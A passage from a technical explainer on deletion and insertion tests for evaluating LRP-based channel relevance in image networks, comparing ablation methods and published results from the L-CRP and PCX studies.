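where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ perturbations. In one of the paper's experiments, the AOPC of a small image classifier rose during training along with its accuracy. A larger area can therefore come from a better network as well as from a better explanation, so areas are comparable only within one network.

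Dreyer and colleagues applied the procedure to hidden channels. Removing a channel is in one respect more natural than removing a pixel, because a ReLU channel outputs zero when it doesn't detect its feature, whereas every pixel value is a colour and none means "no information".

### The procedure

For one image and one layer with $n$ channels, the deletion test has five steps:

1. Run the network on the image and record the class score $f_0$.
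2. Compute the relevance of every channel, summed over positions, and sort the channels from highest to lowest.
3. Set the first channel on the list to zero at every position, rerun the layers above, and record the new score $f_1$.
4. Set the next channel to zero as well and record $f_2$. Continue until all $n$ channels are at zero.
5. Compute the average height of the curve, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}(f_{k-1}+f_k)$, which is the area under it on a scale from 0 to 1, and average this over many images.

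The insertion test uses the same list, starting with all $n$ channels at zero and restoring their original activations one at a time. In both tests, the relevances are computed only once, on the intact network.

Dreyer and colleagues ran both tests in several layers on 100 randomly chosen predictions per model and averaged the results over layers. For object detectors, they recorded the class logit (the raw class score) of one predicted box. For segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, they recorded the mean change in the logits across the predicted object.

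Papers differ in whether a higher or lower deletion score is better. *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, 2025) describes the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Dreyer and colleagues report the area over the deletion curve, so higher is better in both their deletion and insertion tests.

### Why the two tests can disagree

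The three-channel example has the output $f = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2A - C) + \mathrm{ReLU}(B + C)$, with A = 2, B = 1 and C = 3. LRP-0 ranks the channels in the order A, B, C, and LRP-z+ ranks them in the order A, C, B.

| | Deletion curve | Area (lower is better) | Insertion curve | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 8, 4, 3, 0 | 3.67 | 0, 16, 17, 8 | 12.33 |
| LRP-z+ | 8, 4, 1, 0 | 3.00 | 0, 16, 7, 8 | 9.00 |

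Of the six possible orders of these channels, LRP-z+'s order (A, C, B) has the lowest (best) deletion area, and LRP-0's order (A, B, C) has the highest (best) insertion area. No order is best on both tests.

This happens because the effect of C depends on A. While A is present, C reduces the first ReLU unit's activation and so lowers the output. Without A, that unit is already off, and C only raises the output, through the second unit. The deletion test removes A first and so measures C in A's absence, where C contributes more to the output than B does. The insertion test restores A first, and restoring C next lowers the output from 16 to 7. Without such interactions, as when only a linear layer follows, the same order scores best on both tests.

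Inserting the most relevant channels first produces the same states as deleting the least relevant first, in reverse order. After $k$ insertions, only the top $k$ channels are present, so the insertion test measures how well the network performs with those channels alone. The deletion test removes the most relevant channels first and measures how well the network performs without them.

### Choices that change the result

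The recorded output can be the logit or the softmax probability. Suppose a two-class network gives an image a logit of 6 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", so the probability of "dog" is 99.8%. If deleting one channel lowers only the dog logit, from 6 to 3, the probability falls by 4.5 percentage points. If deleting a second channel then lowers it from 3 to 0, the probability falls by another 45 points. Deleting a channel that supports both classes equally doesn't change the probability, however much it changes the logits. Since LRP usually starts from the logit, a logit curve tests more directly what the relevances describe.

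In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared the logit of one class with two other measures, the change in the model's loss and the divergence between the full output distributions. They also checked whether such measures give consistent results, and they rejected as unreliable a measure that combined the change in loss with a very small, gradient-style perturbation.

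Channels with negative relevance can be ranked by signed or absolute value. In the example, LRP-0 gives C a relevance of −9, which puts it last in a signed ranking. In an absolute ranking C comes second, so the order is A, C, B, the same as for LRP-z+. The two rules would then get the same test results, although they differ on whether C supports the class. A signed ranking suits tests that measure how far the class score falls, while an absolute ranking suits tests that measure the size of the change in either direction.

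Researchers can rank the channels separately for each image or once per class, using average relevances. CRP explains single predictions, so the per-image ranking tests it directly. A per-class ranking can be tested on new images, but it places a channel low if that channel is decisive in only a few images, such as those with a watermark. A poor per-class curve therefore doesn't show that the individual relevances are wrong.

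The choice of layer also matters, because lower layers have more nonlinear steps between their channels and the output. Averaging over layers can hide that a rule works well near the output but badly in lower layers.

The length of the curve also affects the result. In the example, the two rules are tied after one deletion and differ only after the second. In a layer with 512 channels, the area under the full curve gives equal weight to the first removal and the 400th, although little of the normal computation is left by then. Someone who looks only at the ten most relevant channels needs the results for the first ten steps.

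A falling curve means little without a baseline, because almost any deletion order eventually lowers the score. In the example, the average area over all six orders is 6.67 for both tests, so both LRP rules beat a random order on each test. Ranking by activation gives C, A, B, with a deletion area of 7.33 and an insertion area of 4.67, both worse than random. In real networks, activation is usually a harder baseline to beat than a random order, because zeroing a strongly active channel is a larger intervention than zeroing a barely active one, whatever the channel's role.

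### What to put in place of a removed channel

Deletion tests most often replace a channel's activation with zero. Mean ablation instead uses the channel's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input drawn at random.

The value that replaces a deleted channel's activation can change which ranking does better on the deletion test. Suppose each of the three channels has an average activation of 1. With mean ablation, the deletion curve is 8, 4, 4, 6 for LRP-0 and 8, 4, 6, 6 for LRP-z+, so LRP-0 now does better.

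| Replacement | Ranking | Deletion area | Insertion area | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | LRP-0 | 3.67 | 12.33 | 8.67 |
| Zero | LRP-z+ | 3.00 | 9.00 | 6.00 |
| Mean | LRP-0 | 5.00 | 11.67 | 6.67 |
| Mean | LRP-z+ | 5.67 | 9.67 | 4.00 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation measure different things. Suppose a channel with activation $\bar a_c$ and dataset average $\mu_c$ feeds directly into a linear layer with weight $w_c$. Replacing the activation with zero lowers the class score by $w_c \bar a_c$, while replacing it with the average lowers the score by $w_c(\bar a_c - \mu_c)$. If the channel is equally active in every image, mean ablation leaves the score unchanged, while zero ablation removes the channel's whole contribution. LRP-0 is guaranteed to give the optimal order in such a layer only if the replacement is zero.

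#### Separating the ranking from the replacement

Most of the evidence on how much the replacement matters comes from tests that perturb pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, note that different ways of perturbing pixels produce conflicting rankings of explanation methods. Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, built an open benchmark of eight methods on six model architectures because earlier work had used inconsistent settings.

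Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the test set-up affects the ranking of heatmap methods. They compared six methods and a random order on 100 photographs in 40 set-ups, which combined five ways of filling removed patches, four patch counts and two differently trained ResNet-50 models. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most relevant patches were deleted first, and 23 when the least relevant were deleted first.

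Some of the rankings disagreed about which methods were best. When patches from random training images filled the gaps, Integrated Gradients beat LRP and the plain gradient in the most-relevant-first test but lost to both in the least-relevant-first test. When a diffusion model, a type of image generator, filled the gaps with plausible content, both results reversed.

Blücher and colleagues traced much of the conflict to the random baseline. If the replacement damages the image so badly that even random deletions quickly ruin the prediction, a good explanation can do little better than random in the most-relevant-first test. The same is true of the least-relevant-first test if the prediction survives most random deletions. Their solution, the symmetric relevance gain, is the area under the least-relevant-first curve minus the area under the most-relevant-first curve. The subtraction cancels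 the random baseline, so a random order scores zero on average.

With this measure, the 40 set-ups produced only seven different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. LRP's score also varied less across set-ups, with a variance of 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for its gains over the random baseline in the two separate tests.

For channels, the symmetric gain is the insertion area minus the deletion area, shown in the last column of the table. LRP-0 has the higher gain under both replacements, although which method does better on the deletion test alone depends on the replacement. The gain is more stable because it combines two results, but those results may differ for a good reason. It doesn't show whether a ranking is better at finding channels that the network needs or channels that suffice.

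#### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that replacing a component's value can hurt a model's performance in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or gives it contradictory signals that did not occur in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects the component's importance.

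Their method replaces the component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage. A random replacement gives an average of the losses from different constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Since the optimal constant also contains no information about the input, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from other replacements entirely to spoofing.

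They tested the method on GPT-2 small with the name-completion task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By their argument, most of the damage from zero ablation therefore came from spoofing. These components were attention heads and dense layers, for which zero has no special meaning, so the percentages may be quite different for ReLU channels.

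In general, no formula gives the optimal constant, so it has to be found numerically. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts the search at the component's mean and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent to minimise the model's error on the task. Li and Janson instead minimise the difference from the intact model's predictions. Their objective suits a test of faithfulness better because it also preserves the model's mistakes. If a channel feeds only a linear layer and the loss is squared error, the optimal constant is the channel's mean.

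Optimal ablation is awkward to use in a deletion curve. The best constant to replace one channel may not be the best when 50 others are missing too, so every step of every curve could need its own optimisation. The constants also minimise average damage over a dataset, while a relevance score describes one prediction.

### States the network has never been in

The most common objection to deletion tests is that setting half of a network's channels to zero puts it in a state that never occurred in training. The output may then change more because that state is unusual than because information is missing. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this point for pixel flipping, where the score falls both because information is lost and because isolated missing pixels look unnatural.

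Kumar and colleagues tested whether deleting concepts produces abnormal activations inside a ResNet-50. They removed ten concepts one by one from an intermediate layer and used an automatic detector to flag images with abnormal activations. When the concepts came from clustering or non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits activations into additive parts, the share of flagged images rose as more concepts were removed. The share stayed at zero for concepts from principal component analysis, because deleting these moves the activations towards their mean.

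The detector is crude, since it also classified a layer of all zeros as normal, though hardly any photograph would produce one. The removed concepts were groups of image positions or directions across many channels, so the experiment doesn't show how soon ablating individual channels produces abnormal activations.

The score can also fall steeply at first for reasons other than a good ranking. In a pixel-flipping experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the score fell fastest at first under Integrated Gradients and then stagnated. The paper connects this to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network without removing the evidence for the class. Such inputs did not arise with LRP.

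The objection is probably weaker for the first few deletions, because a single ReLU channel is already zero in many ordinary images. Stopping the curve early avoids the worst states. Comparing with a random order also helps, because both curves have the same number of channels missing at each step. This control is imperfect, since removing strongly active channels may disturb the layer more than removing inactive ones.

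Another approach, used in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021), is to weight each perturbed image by how closely it resembles the training data. On a ResNet-50, this improved the deletion score of RISE, which builds heatmaps from randomly masked images, by 13.79%, or by 25.04% with a corrected version of the score.

Training can also make removal less disruptive. Blücher and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 models, and the one trained on more heavily altered images still recognised the class when constant patches covered much of the picture. However, retraining a network for the test would produce a different network from the one that needed explaining.

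### Redundant channels

When two channels carry the same information, removing one of them can have little effect on the output. Suppose the output is $\max(D, E) + G$, with D = 2, E = 1.9 and G = 1. The output is 3, and LRP passes the relevance of the maximum to the larger input, so D gets 2, E gets 0 and G gets 1. Removing D lowers the output by only 0.1, because the maximum is then E, which is 1.9.

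Deleting channels in order of relevance gives the curve 3, 2.9, 1.9, 0. Deleting G first gives 3, 2, 1.9, 0, which is better because the output falls sooner, even though D supplied twice as much of the original output as G. The relevance order does better on the insertion test, with a curve of 0, 2, 3, 3 against 0, 1, 3, 3. A poor deletion result can therefore mean that the network has a backup for its most relevant channels.

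In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) compared 14 heatmap methods on 10 image models, mostly vision transformers. Among other measures, they used Faithfulness Correlation, which hides random sets of pixels and correlates the fall in the output with the relevance of the hidden pixels. The scores were indistinguishable from noise for every combination of model and method, which they attributed to the models' robustness to masking.

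One measure they used instead was agreement with Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. In the example, D and E would have Shapley values of 1.05 and 0.95, so the two channels get similar credit. Computing exact Shapley values for hundreds of channels is infeasible, and estimating them by sampling takes many runs of the network. Shapley values also depend on outputs with many channels missing, so they have the same problem of abnormal states.

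### Scores that resemble the test

Gradient-based scores may have an advantage in deletion tests because the first step zeroes a single channel, and LRP-0 and Input×Gradient are first-order estimates of the effect of doing that. LRP-z+ has no such connection to the test. Kumar and colleagues worry more generally that researchers can design a method that does well under one way of deleting concepts but may do much worse under another.

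Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values for pixels using one method of filling in missing patches, then tested them with the same method or a different one. The symmetric gain was 0.47 when the methods matched and 0.40 with the worst mismatch. LRP scored 0.35, so Shapley values did better even without the match.

Whether the advantage is unfair depends on what the relevance is for. If the goal is to predict what happens when channels are set to zero, the best score is the one that predicts it most accurately. The advantage is more of a concern if relevance is read as a share of the evidence. One way to check is to repeat the test with mean ablation, for which the matching first-order estimate is the gradient times the difference between the activation and its mean. If LRP-0 still performs best, its success is less likely to come from its resemblance to the test.

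### When the concepts are the channels themselves

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja criticize deletion tests more broadly. They examine methods that automatically discover concepts as directions in a layer's activations, and find that new methods tended to be published with their own faithfulness tests, which deleted concepts from pixels, weights or activations. They reject all such tests because it is unclear how to delete a concept without affecting others, and because the resulting states may be unlike anything in the training data.

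Their alternative is a surrogate, a simple formula that predicts the network's output from the explanation alone. An explanation is faithful to the extent that this prediction is right for all classes. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), applies to the final linear layer and predicts the score of class $i$ as

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the strength of concept $k$ in the image and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its importance for the class. (For simplicity, the formula leaves out the sum over image positions.)

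To validate SURF, Kumar and Ahuja took a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the final layer, and randomised its importances, then its concepts as well. The SURF errors grew at each stage. An older measure still gave a perfect score after the importances were randomised, because it does not use them. Kumar and Ahuja did not check deletion tests this way.

None of the seven methods evaluated was faithful by this standard. The best, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195 in object classification, which means 19.5% of the predicted probability would have to move to other classes to match the network's output. Another method, ICE, matched the network's top class for 98.9% of images but had an error of 0.628.

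Parts of this critique don't apply when every channel is a concept. Kumar and Ahuja attribute many of the errors to concepts that cannot reconstruct the layer, especially for images of other classes. The full set of channels has no reconstruction error because it is the layer. In the final layer, with the class weights as importances, SURF's formula gives the network's class scores exactly, apart from the bias. This holds only for the full set, so a user who sees five of the 2,048 channels in the final layer of a ResNet-50 still has an incomplete account of the prediction.

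The worry about disturbing other concepts also mostly disappears. Li, Jin and colleagues define the ablation of a concept with direction $v$ as the smallest change to the activations $h$ that brings its strength $v^{\mathsf T}h$ to zero:

$$h' = h - \frac{v^{\mathsf T} h}{v^{\mathsf T} v}\, v.$$

If $h = (2, 1)$, removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). This also lowers the strength of an overlapping concept with direction (1, 1) from 3 to 1. A channel's direction has a single nonzero entry, so removing it sets that channel to zero and leaves the others unchanged. However, if several channels respond to fur, zeroing one of them doesn't remove fur from the layer.

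The objection about abnormal states applies fully to channels, except in the last layer, where Kumar and colleagues concede that the linear relation to the output weakens it. The demand to look at all classes also applies, because a deletion curve for "dog" can't distinguish a channel that supports only "dog" from one that raises the score of every animal. Recording the other logits during the same runs would distinguish them with almost no extra computation.

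SURF cannot replace deletion tests for channel relevance because, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge, it doesn't extend to intermediate layers, where CRP is most useful. A surrogate that added up each image's relevances would work in any layer, but every rule that conserves relevance would pass, even the flat rule. Deletion and insertion curves can tell such rules apart because they depend on how each rule divides the total.

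## Deletion and insertion results for relevance, activation and different LRP rules

Most of the evidence on channel relevance in deletion and insertion tests comes from two comparisons by the Berlin group that developed CRP. In both, ranking channels by LRP relevance beat ranking them by activation in nearly every case. The advantage varied greatly between networks, and no LRP rule was best in all of them.

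### Object detectors and segmentation models

The advantage was larger in the tests of L-CRP, which extends CRP to object detection and segmentation. Dreyer and colleagues tested two segmentation models, UNet and DeepLabV3+, and two object detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. They ranked channels using three LRP rules, the gradient, activation and GradCAM. GradCAM, best known as a heatmap method, multiplies a channel's activations by the channel's average gradient, and the results can be summed over positions to score the channel.

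The table shows the published results from 2023, with the deletion score before the slash and the insertion score after it. Higher is better in both tests, and bold marks the best score. The scores are in units of each model's logits, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Ranking | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z+ | 4.24 / 4.64 | 2.52 / 2.62 | 1.89 / 2.49 | 1.23 / 1.66 |
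| LRP-γ | 4.51 / 5.16 | 2.78 / 2.75 | 2.07 / 2.63 | 1.34 / **1.72** |
| LRP-ε | **4.54** / **5.38** | 3.25 / 3.29 | **2.43** / **2.79** | **1.42** / 1.42 |
| GradCAM | 4.41 / 5.27 | **3.79** / **3.91** | 1.81 / 2.37 | 1.11 / 1.25 |
| Gradient | 4.45 / 5.25 | 3.66 / 3.77 | 1.81 / 2.36 | 1.10 / 1.23 |
| Activation | 2.83 / 3.49 | 2.10 / 2.36 | 1.49 / 2.17 | 0.82 / 1.14 |

Activation came last on both tests in all four models. LRP-ε's deletion scores were 55% to 73% higher. Dreyer and colleagues expected this result because a strongly active channel may be responding to a different object in the scene.

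LRP-ε had the best score in five of the eight comparisons, GradCAM in two and LRP-γ in one. In the deletion test on UNet, LRP-ε, LRP-γ, GradCAM and the gradient differed very little. On DeepLabV3+, GradCAM's deletion score was 17% higher than that of LRP-ε, while on YOLOv5 LRP-ε scored 34% better than GradCAM.

GradCAM's poor results on the detectors may come from averaging the gradient over the image, because a detector's score for one box depends mostly on part of the image. Suppose a channel has two positions, one on the chosen object with activation 0 and gradient 1, and one elsewhere with activation 4 and gradient 0. Input×Gradient gives the channel a relevance of 0 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 0, which is right to first order. GradCAM multiplies the total activation of 4 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gives it 2. In segmentation, this error may matter less because the explained output often covers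 a larger area, and averaging may also remove some noise from the gradient. The experiment did not test either explanation.

#### Differences between the preprint and the published version

In the study's November 2022 preprint, LRP-ε had a deletion score of 4.32 on UNet, below LRP-z+ (4.57), the gradient (4.81) and LRP-γ (4.90), but in the published version it is the best of all the methods. The results for the other three models hardly changed between versions.

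One known difference is how the backward pass starts in segmentation models. In the preprint, Dreyer and colleagues gave every pixel of the predicted object a relevance of 1, while in the published version they used each pixel's logit. This cannot be the whole explanation, because UNet's score for maximum activation, which needs no backward pass, also fell, from 3.03 to 2.83. Something else about the UNet test must have changed, perhaps the sample of 100 predictions. Whatever the cause, the UNet results provide little evidence for preferring one LRP rule over another.

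The preprint also has separate results for maximum and mean activation. The published table has a single activation row, whose values nearly match the preprint's maximum activation. On three of the models the choice made little difference, but on YOLOv6 mean activation did much better:

| Ranking on YOLOv6 (preprint) | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-z+ | 1.20 | 1.65 |
| LRP-γ | 1.34 | 1.72 |
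| LRP-ε | 1.45 | 1.37 |
| Gradient | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| Maximum activation | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Mean activation | 1.00 | 1.35 |

In the insertion test, mean activation did better than the gradient and nearly as well as LRP-ε. The published finding that activation always does worse therefore depends partly on how activation was summarised. Mean activation still did worse than all three LRP rules on YOLOv6, and in the deletion test it also did worse than the gradient.

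#### Early and late removals

Dreyer and colleagues report that the output often falls fastest at first under LRP-ε, GradCAM and the gradient, but that LRP-γ and LRP-z+ often do better as more channels are deleted. They illustrate this with the deletion curves for one layer of UNet. They attribute the early drop to the gradient, which accurately measures how the output responds to small changes, and think LRP-γ and LRP-z+ filter out noise and so capture which features matter more globally.

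The three-channel example shows how this can happen. Once A is removed, C's only effect is to support the output, so C should be removed next. The LRP-z+ ranking has this order, but the LRP-0 ranking puts C last.

LRP-ε had the highest deletion score of the three LRP rules on all four models, although the other rules did better later on. Its early lead must usually have been larger than its later deficit.

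If the explanation is right, LRP-γ should do better relative to LRP-ε on insertion than on deletion, because insertion starts with every channel at zero, far from the state in which the gradient was measured. This holds for the detectors, where LRP-γ's score rises from 85% of LRP-ε's on deletion to 94% on insertion for YOLOv5, and from 94% to 121% for YOLOv6. For the segmentation models it falls slightly, from 99% to 96% for UNet and from 86% to 84% for DeepLabV3+. The explanation is therefore plausible but doesn't account for all the results.

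Dreyer and colleagues tested about 20 layers per model, and they report in the preprint that a single method's scores could vary strongly between layers, which the averages don't show. They attribute this to shortcut connections, which let information bypass some layers. In UNet, the scores fell towards the deepest part of the encoder, the half of the network that compresses the image. Removing channels there did less damage because much of the information had already bypassed these layers through shortcuts from earlier ones. A low score in such a layer may therefore reflect the layer's small role rather than a bad ranking.

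### Image classifiers and prototypes

Relevance had a much smaller advantage in the other comparison, which used image classifiers. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) introduced Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which compare a prediction with typical predictions of the same class. They grouped the channel relevances of a class's training images with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as overlapping clusters, and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. For "flamingo", one prototype might represent birds standing in water. A user can then see that the network relied more on "water" and less on "red" than usual.

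In the deletion test, Dreyer and colleagues ordered the channels for removal by their relevances in the nearest prototype of the class, not in the image itself. A channel that mattered only in that image could therefore be removed late. The test shows whether typical relevances predict the effects of removal, so it is less direct evidence about CRP's scores for single predictions.

They tested VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 on 20 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and averaged the scores over layers. The composite uses LRP-z+ in convolutional layers and LRP-ε in dense layers. The table gives the deletion scores, where higher is better, with standard errors from eight subsets of 300 images in total.

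| Ranking | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 12.2 ± 0.07 | **14.2** ± 0.11 | 7.4 ± 0.03 |
| Input×Gradient | 12.2 ± 0.07 | **14.2** ± 0.11 | 6.7 ± 0.03 |
| LRP composite | **12.6** ± 0.07 | 13.6 ± 0.12 | **7.5** ± 0.03 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 12.0 ± 0.07 | 13.0 ± 0.11 | 6.0 ± 0.02 |
| Maximum activation | 11.9 ± 0.07 | 12.5 ± 0.10 | 6.3 ± 0.03 |
| Mean activation | 11.1 ± 0.06 | 13.1 ± 0.11 | 5.9 ± 0.03 |

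LRP-ε, Input×Gradient and the composite scored better than both kinds of activation on all three networks. Guided Backpropagation scored worse than maximum activation on EfficientNet-B0, and its small differences from the better activation score on the other two networks could be due to chance. Dreyer and colleagues' conclusion that relevance is more faithful than activation therefore holds for the LRP variants and Input×Gradient, but not for every method that uses a backward pass.

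Some of the gaps are small. On VGG-16, LRP-ε scored 12.2 and maximum activation 11.9, a difference of about 2.5%. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.1, so the difference is probably real for these classes. The standard errors don't show whether it would hold for other classes or for another VGG-16 trained from scratch.

The table also has no random baseline, so it is hard to judge how much a gap of 0.3 matters. If a random order scored 5 on VGG-16, LRP-ε would improve on it by 7.2 and activation by 6.9, which is almost the same. If it scored 11.5, the improvements would be 0.7 and 0.4, making LRP-ε's almost twice as large.

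Two differences between the studies could explain why activation did so much better here than in the L-CRP tests. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, so a strongly active channel is more likely to be responding to the object the network has to classify. Averaging over similar images of one class also makes activation more specific to that class, because a channel that responds to an occasional background object gets a low average. The studies differ in both respects, so their results can't separate the two effects.

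The best rule again depended on the network. The composite was ahead of LRP-ε by 0.4 on VGG-16 and behind by 0.6 on ResNet-18. The difference on EfficientNet-B0 was 0.1, which is too small to interpret confidently from rounded scores. LRP-z+, which the composite uses in most layers, had lower deletion scores than LRP-ε on all four L-CRP models, so the VGG-16 result contradicts any general ranking of the rules.

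Dreyer and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes per class. Adding prototypes, which tends to bring the nearest one closer to the individual image, significantly improved the deletion score when they removed only the top 10% of channels, but not when they removed all of them. A few general prototypes seemed to work better for later removals. This resembles the L-CRP curves, where the most local information helped with the first removals and more global information helped later. A score for the whole curve can therefore miss an improvement in the few channels that a user would look at.

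#### Why LRP-ε and Input×Gradient differ on EfficientNet

LRP-ε and Input×Gradient had the same scores on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. This is expected because both networks use ReLUs, and the two methods are almost identical in ReLU networks when ε is tiny. On EfficientNet-B0, LRP-ε scored 7.4 and Input×Gradient scored 6.7.

The most likely reason is that EfficientNet-B0 uses a different nonlinearity. It replaces the ReLU with the SiLU, which multiplies its input $z$ by a factor $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ between 0 and 1. If a unit's relevance is its activation $a_j = z_j\,\sigma(z_j)$ times some coefficient $c_j$, LRP-0 gives input $i$

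$$\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, z_j\,\sigma(z_j)\, c_j = z_{ij}\,\sigma(z_j)\, c_j.$$

LRP thus treats the factor $\sigma(z_j)$ as a constant. The gradient also takes into account that the factor changes with $z_j$, so Input×Gradient replaces $\sigma(z_j)$ with the slope of the SiLU:

$$\sigma(z_j) + z_j\,\sigma(z_j)\,\big(1-\sigma(z_j)\big).$$

| | $z_j = 2$ | $z_j = -2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, both methods | 1 | 0 |
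| SiLU, LRP-0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| SiLU, Input×Gradient | 1.09 | −0.09 |

At $z_j = -2$, the two methods assign relevances of opposite sign to the same input. Such differences can build up over many layers. The LRP factor is also the average slope of the SiLU between 0 and $z_j$, so it gives the exact change in the unit's activation when all its inputs are removed together. The gradient is exact only for very small changes. This may make LRP better at predicting the effects of large deletions. In language models, RelP benefits from the same treatment of smooth nonlinearities.

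EfficientNet-B0 also contains modules that multiply channels by factors computed from the image, which may contribute to the disagreement. Applying both methods to a ReLU version and a SiLU version of the same architecture would show how much the nonlinearity matters.

### Faithfulness and simplicity

A faithful ranking can still be hard for a person to use, because the explanation may involve too many channels or change a lot between similar images. Both studies therefore measured other properties, which largely explain why the studies recommend different rules.

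#### Variation and the number of channels

For L-CRP, Dreyer and colleagues measured how much a channel's relevance varies between predictions of the same class. They first scaled the relevances of each prediction so that their absolute values summed to one. For a class with $m$ predictions $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and a layer with $n$ channels, the variation is the average standard deviation of the channels' relevances:

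$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{c=1}^{n} \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left( R_c(x_i) - \bar R_c \right)^2},$$

where $\bar R_c$ is the channel's average relevance. They also sorted the channels by absolute relevance and counted how many they needed to reach 80% of the total. In the table, the variation comes before the slash and the percentage of channels after it. Lower is simpler for both.

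| Ranking | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z+ | 0.48 / 26.9 | 0.19 / 42.8 | 0.27 / 52.4 | 0.40 / 22.4 |
| LRP-γ | 0.72 / **22.2** | 0.28 / 34.0 | 0.48 / 41.0 | 0.57 / 18.1 |
| LRP-ε | 0.84 / 26.5 | 0.65 / 37.8 | 0.73 / 34.9 | 0.94 / 23.1 |
| GradCAM | 0.81 / 27.1 | 0.60 / **28.3** | 0.89 / **25.0** | 0.96 / **13.8** |
| Gradient | 0.72 / 33.2 | 0.56 / 42.7 | 0.87 / 36.7 | 0.97 / 28.4 |
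| Activation | **0.28** / 61.4 | **0.09** / 63.2 | **0.15** / 68.3 | **0.23** / 45.9 |

Scores can vary little between images and still be uninformative. A score that gave each of 100 channels exactly 1% in every image would never vary, but it would contain no information, and a reader would need 80 channels to reach 80% of the total. Activation comes closest to this pattern. Its scores vary least, but they are spread over so many channels that a reader would need about half to two thirds of them. Some variation is also correct, since a network may use different features to recognise a bus from the front than from the side.

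In all four models, both the deletion score and the variation rise from LRP-z+ to LRP-γ to LRP-ε, so the ranking becomes more faithful by this test but less consistent between images. LRP-γ needs the fewest channels of the three rules on every model except YOLOv5, where LRP-ε needs fewer.

Dreyer and colleagues conclude that LRP-γ is a good compromise in most experiments. The evidence is strongest on UNet, where LRP-γ needs the fewest channels of all the methods and its deletion score is within 1% of the best. The evidence is also strong on YOLOv6, where it has the best insertion score and needs fewer channels than LRP-ε. LRP-γ is a weaker compromise on DeepLabV3+, where its deletion score is 14% below that of LRP-ε and 27% below that of GradCAM, which also needs fewer channels. Someone who wants short explanations and doesn't care about their consistency would choose GradCAM there.

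LRP-ε and the gradient varied most in the lower layers, as they do in pixel heatmaps. This seems to support the usual composite, which uses LRP-ε near the output and LRP-z+ in lower layers. But Dreyer and colleagues also report noisy relevances in some higher layers, such as layer 20 of UNet, and warn that the composite may therefore not always give stable concept explanations.

#### What makes a good prototype

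For PCX, Dreyer and colleagues measured four other properties, all of them scored so that higher is better:

- Stability is how similar the prototypes are when computed from different subsets of the data.
- Sparseness is how far a prototype departs from giving every channel the same score.
- Coverage is the percentage of new images that the prototypes assign to the correct class, out of eight related ones such as eight kinds of snake. Guessing would give 12.5%.
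- Outlier detection is how well the prototypes separate images of those eight classes from images of other classes in the same family. Guessing would give 50%.

The table has one row for each property and network.

| Property and network | LRP-ε | Input×Gradient | LRP composite | Guided Backpropagation | Maximum activation | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, VGG-16 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
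| Stability, ResNet-18 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| Stability, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.1 | 84.1 | 99.0 | 85.9 | 99.1 | 92.8 |
| Sparseness, VGG-16 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 21.0 | 31.1 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| Sparseness, ResNet-18 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 22.8 | 30.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| Sparseness, EfficientNet-B0 | 37.0 | 35.5 | 14.0 | 31.8 | 9.8 | 24.0 |
| Coverage, VGG-16 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 42.3 | 43.6 | 27.5 | 24.8 |
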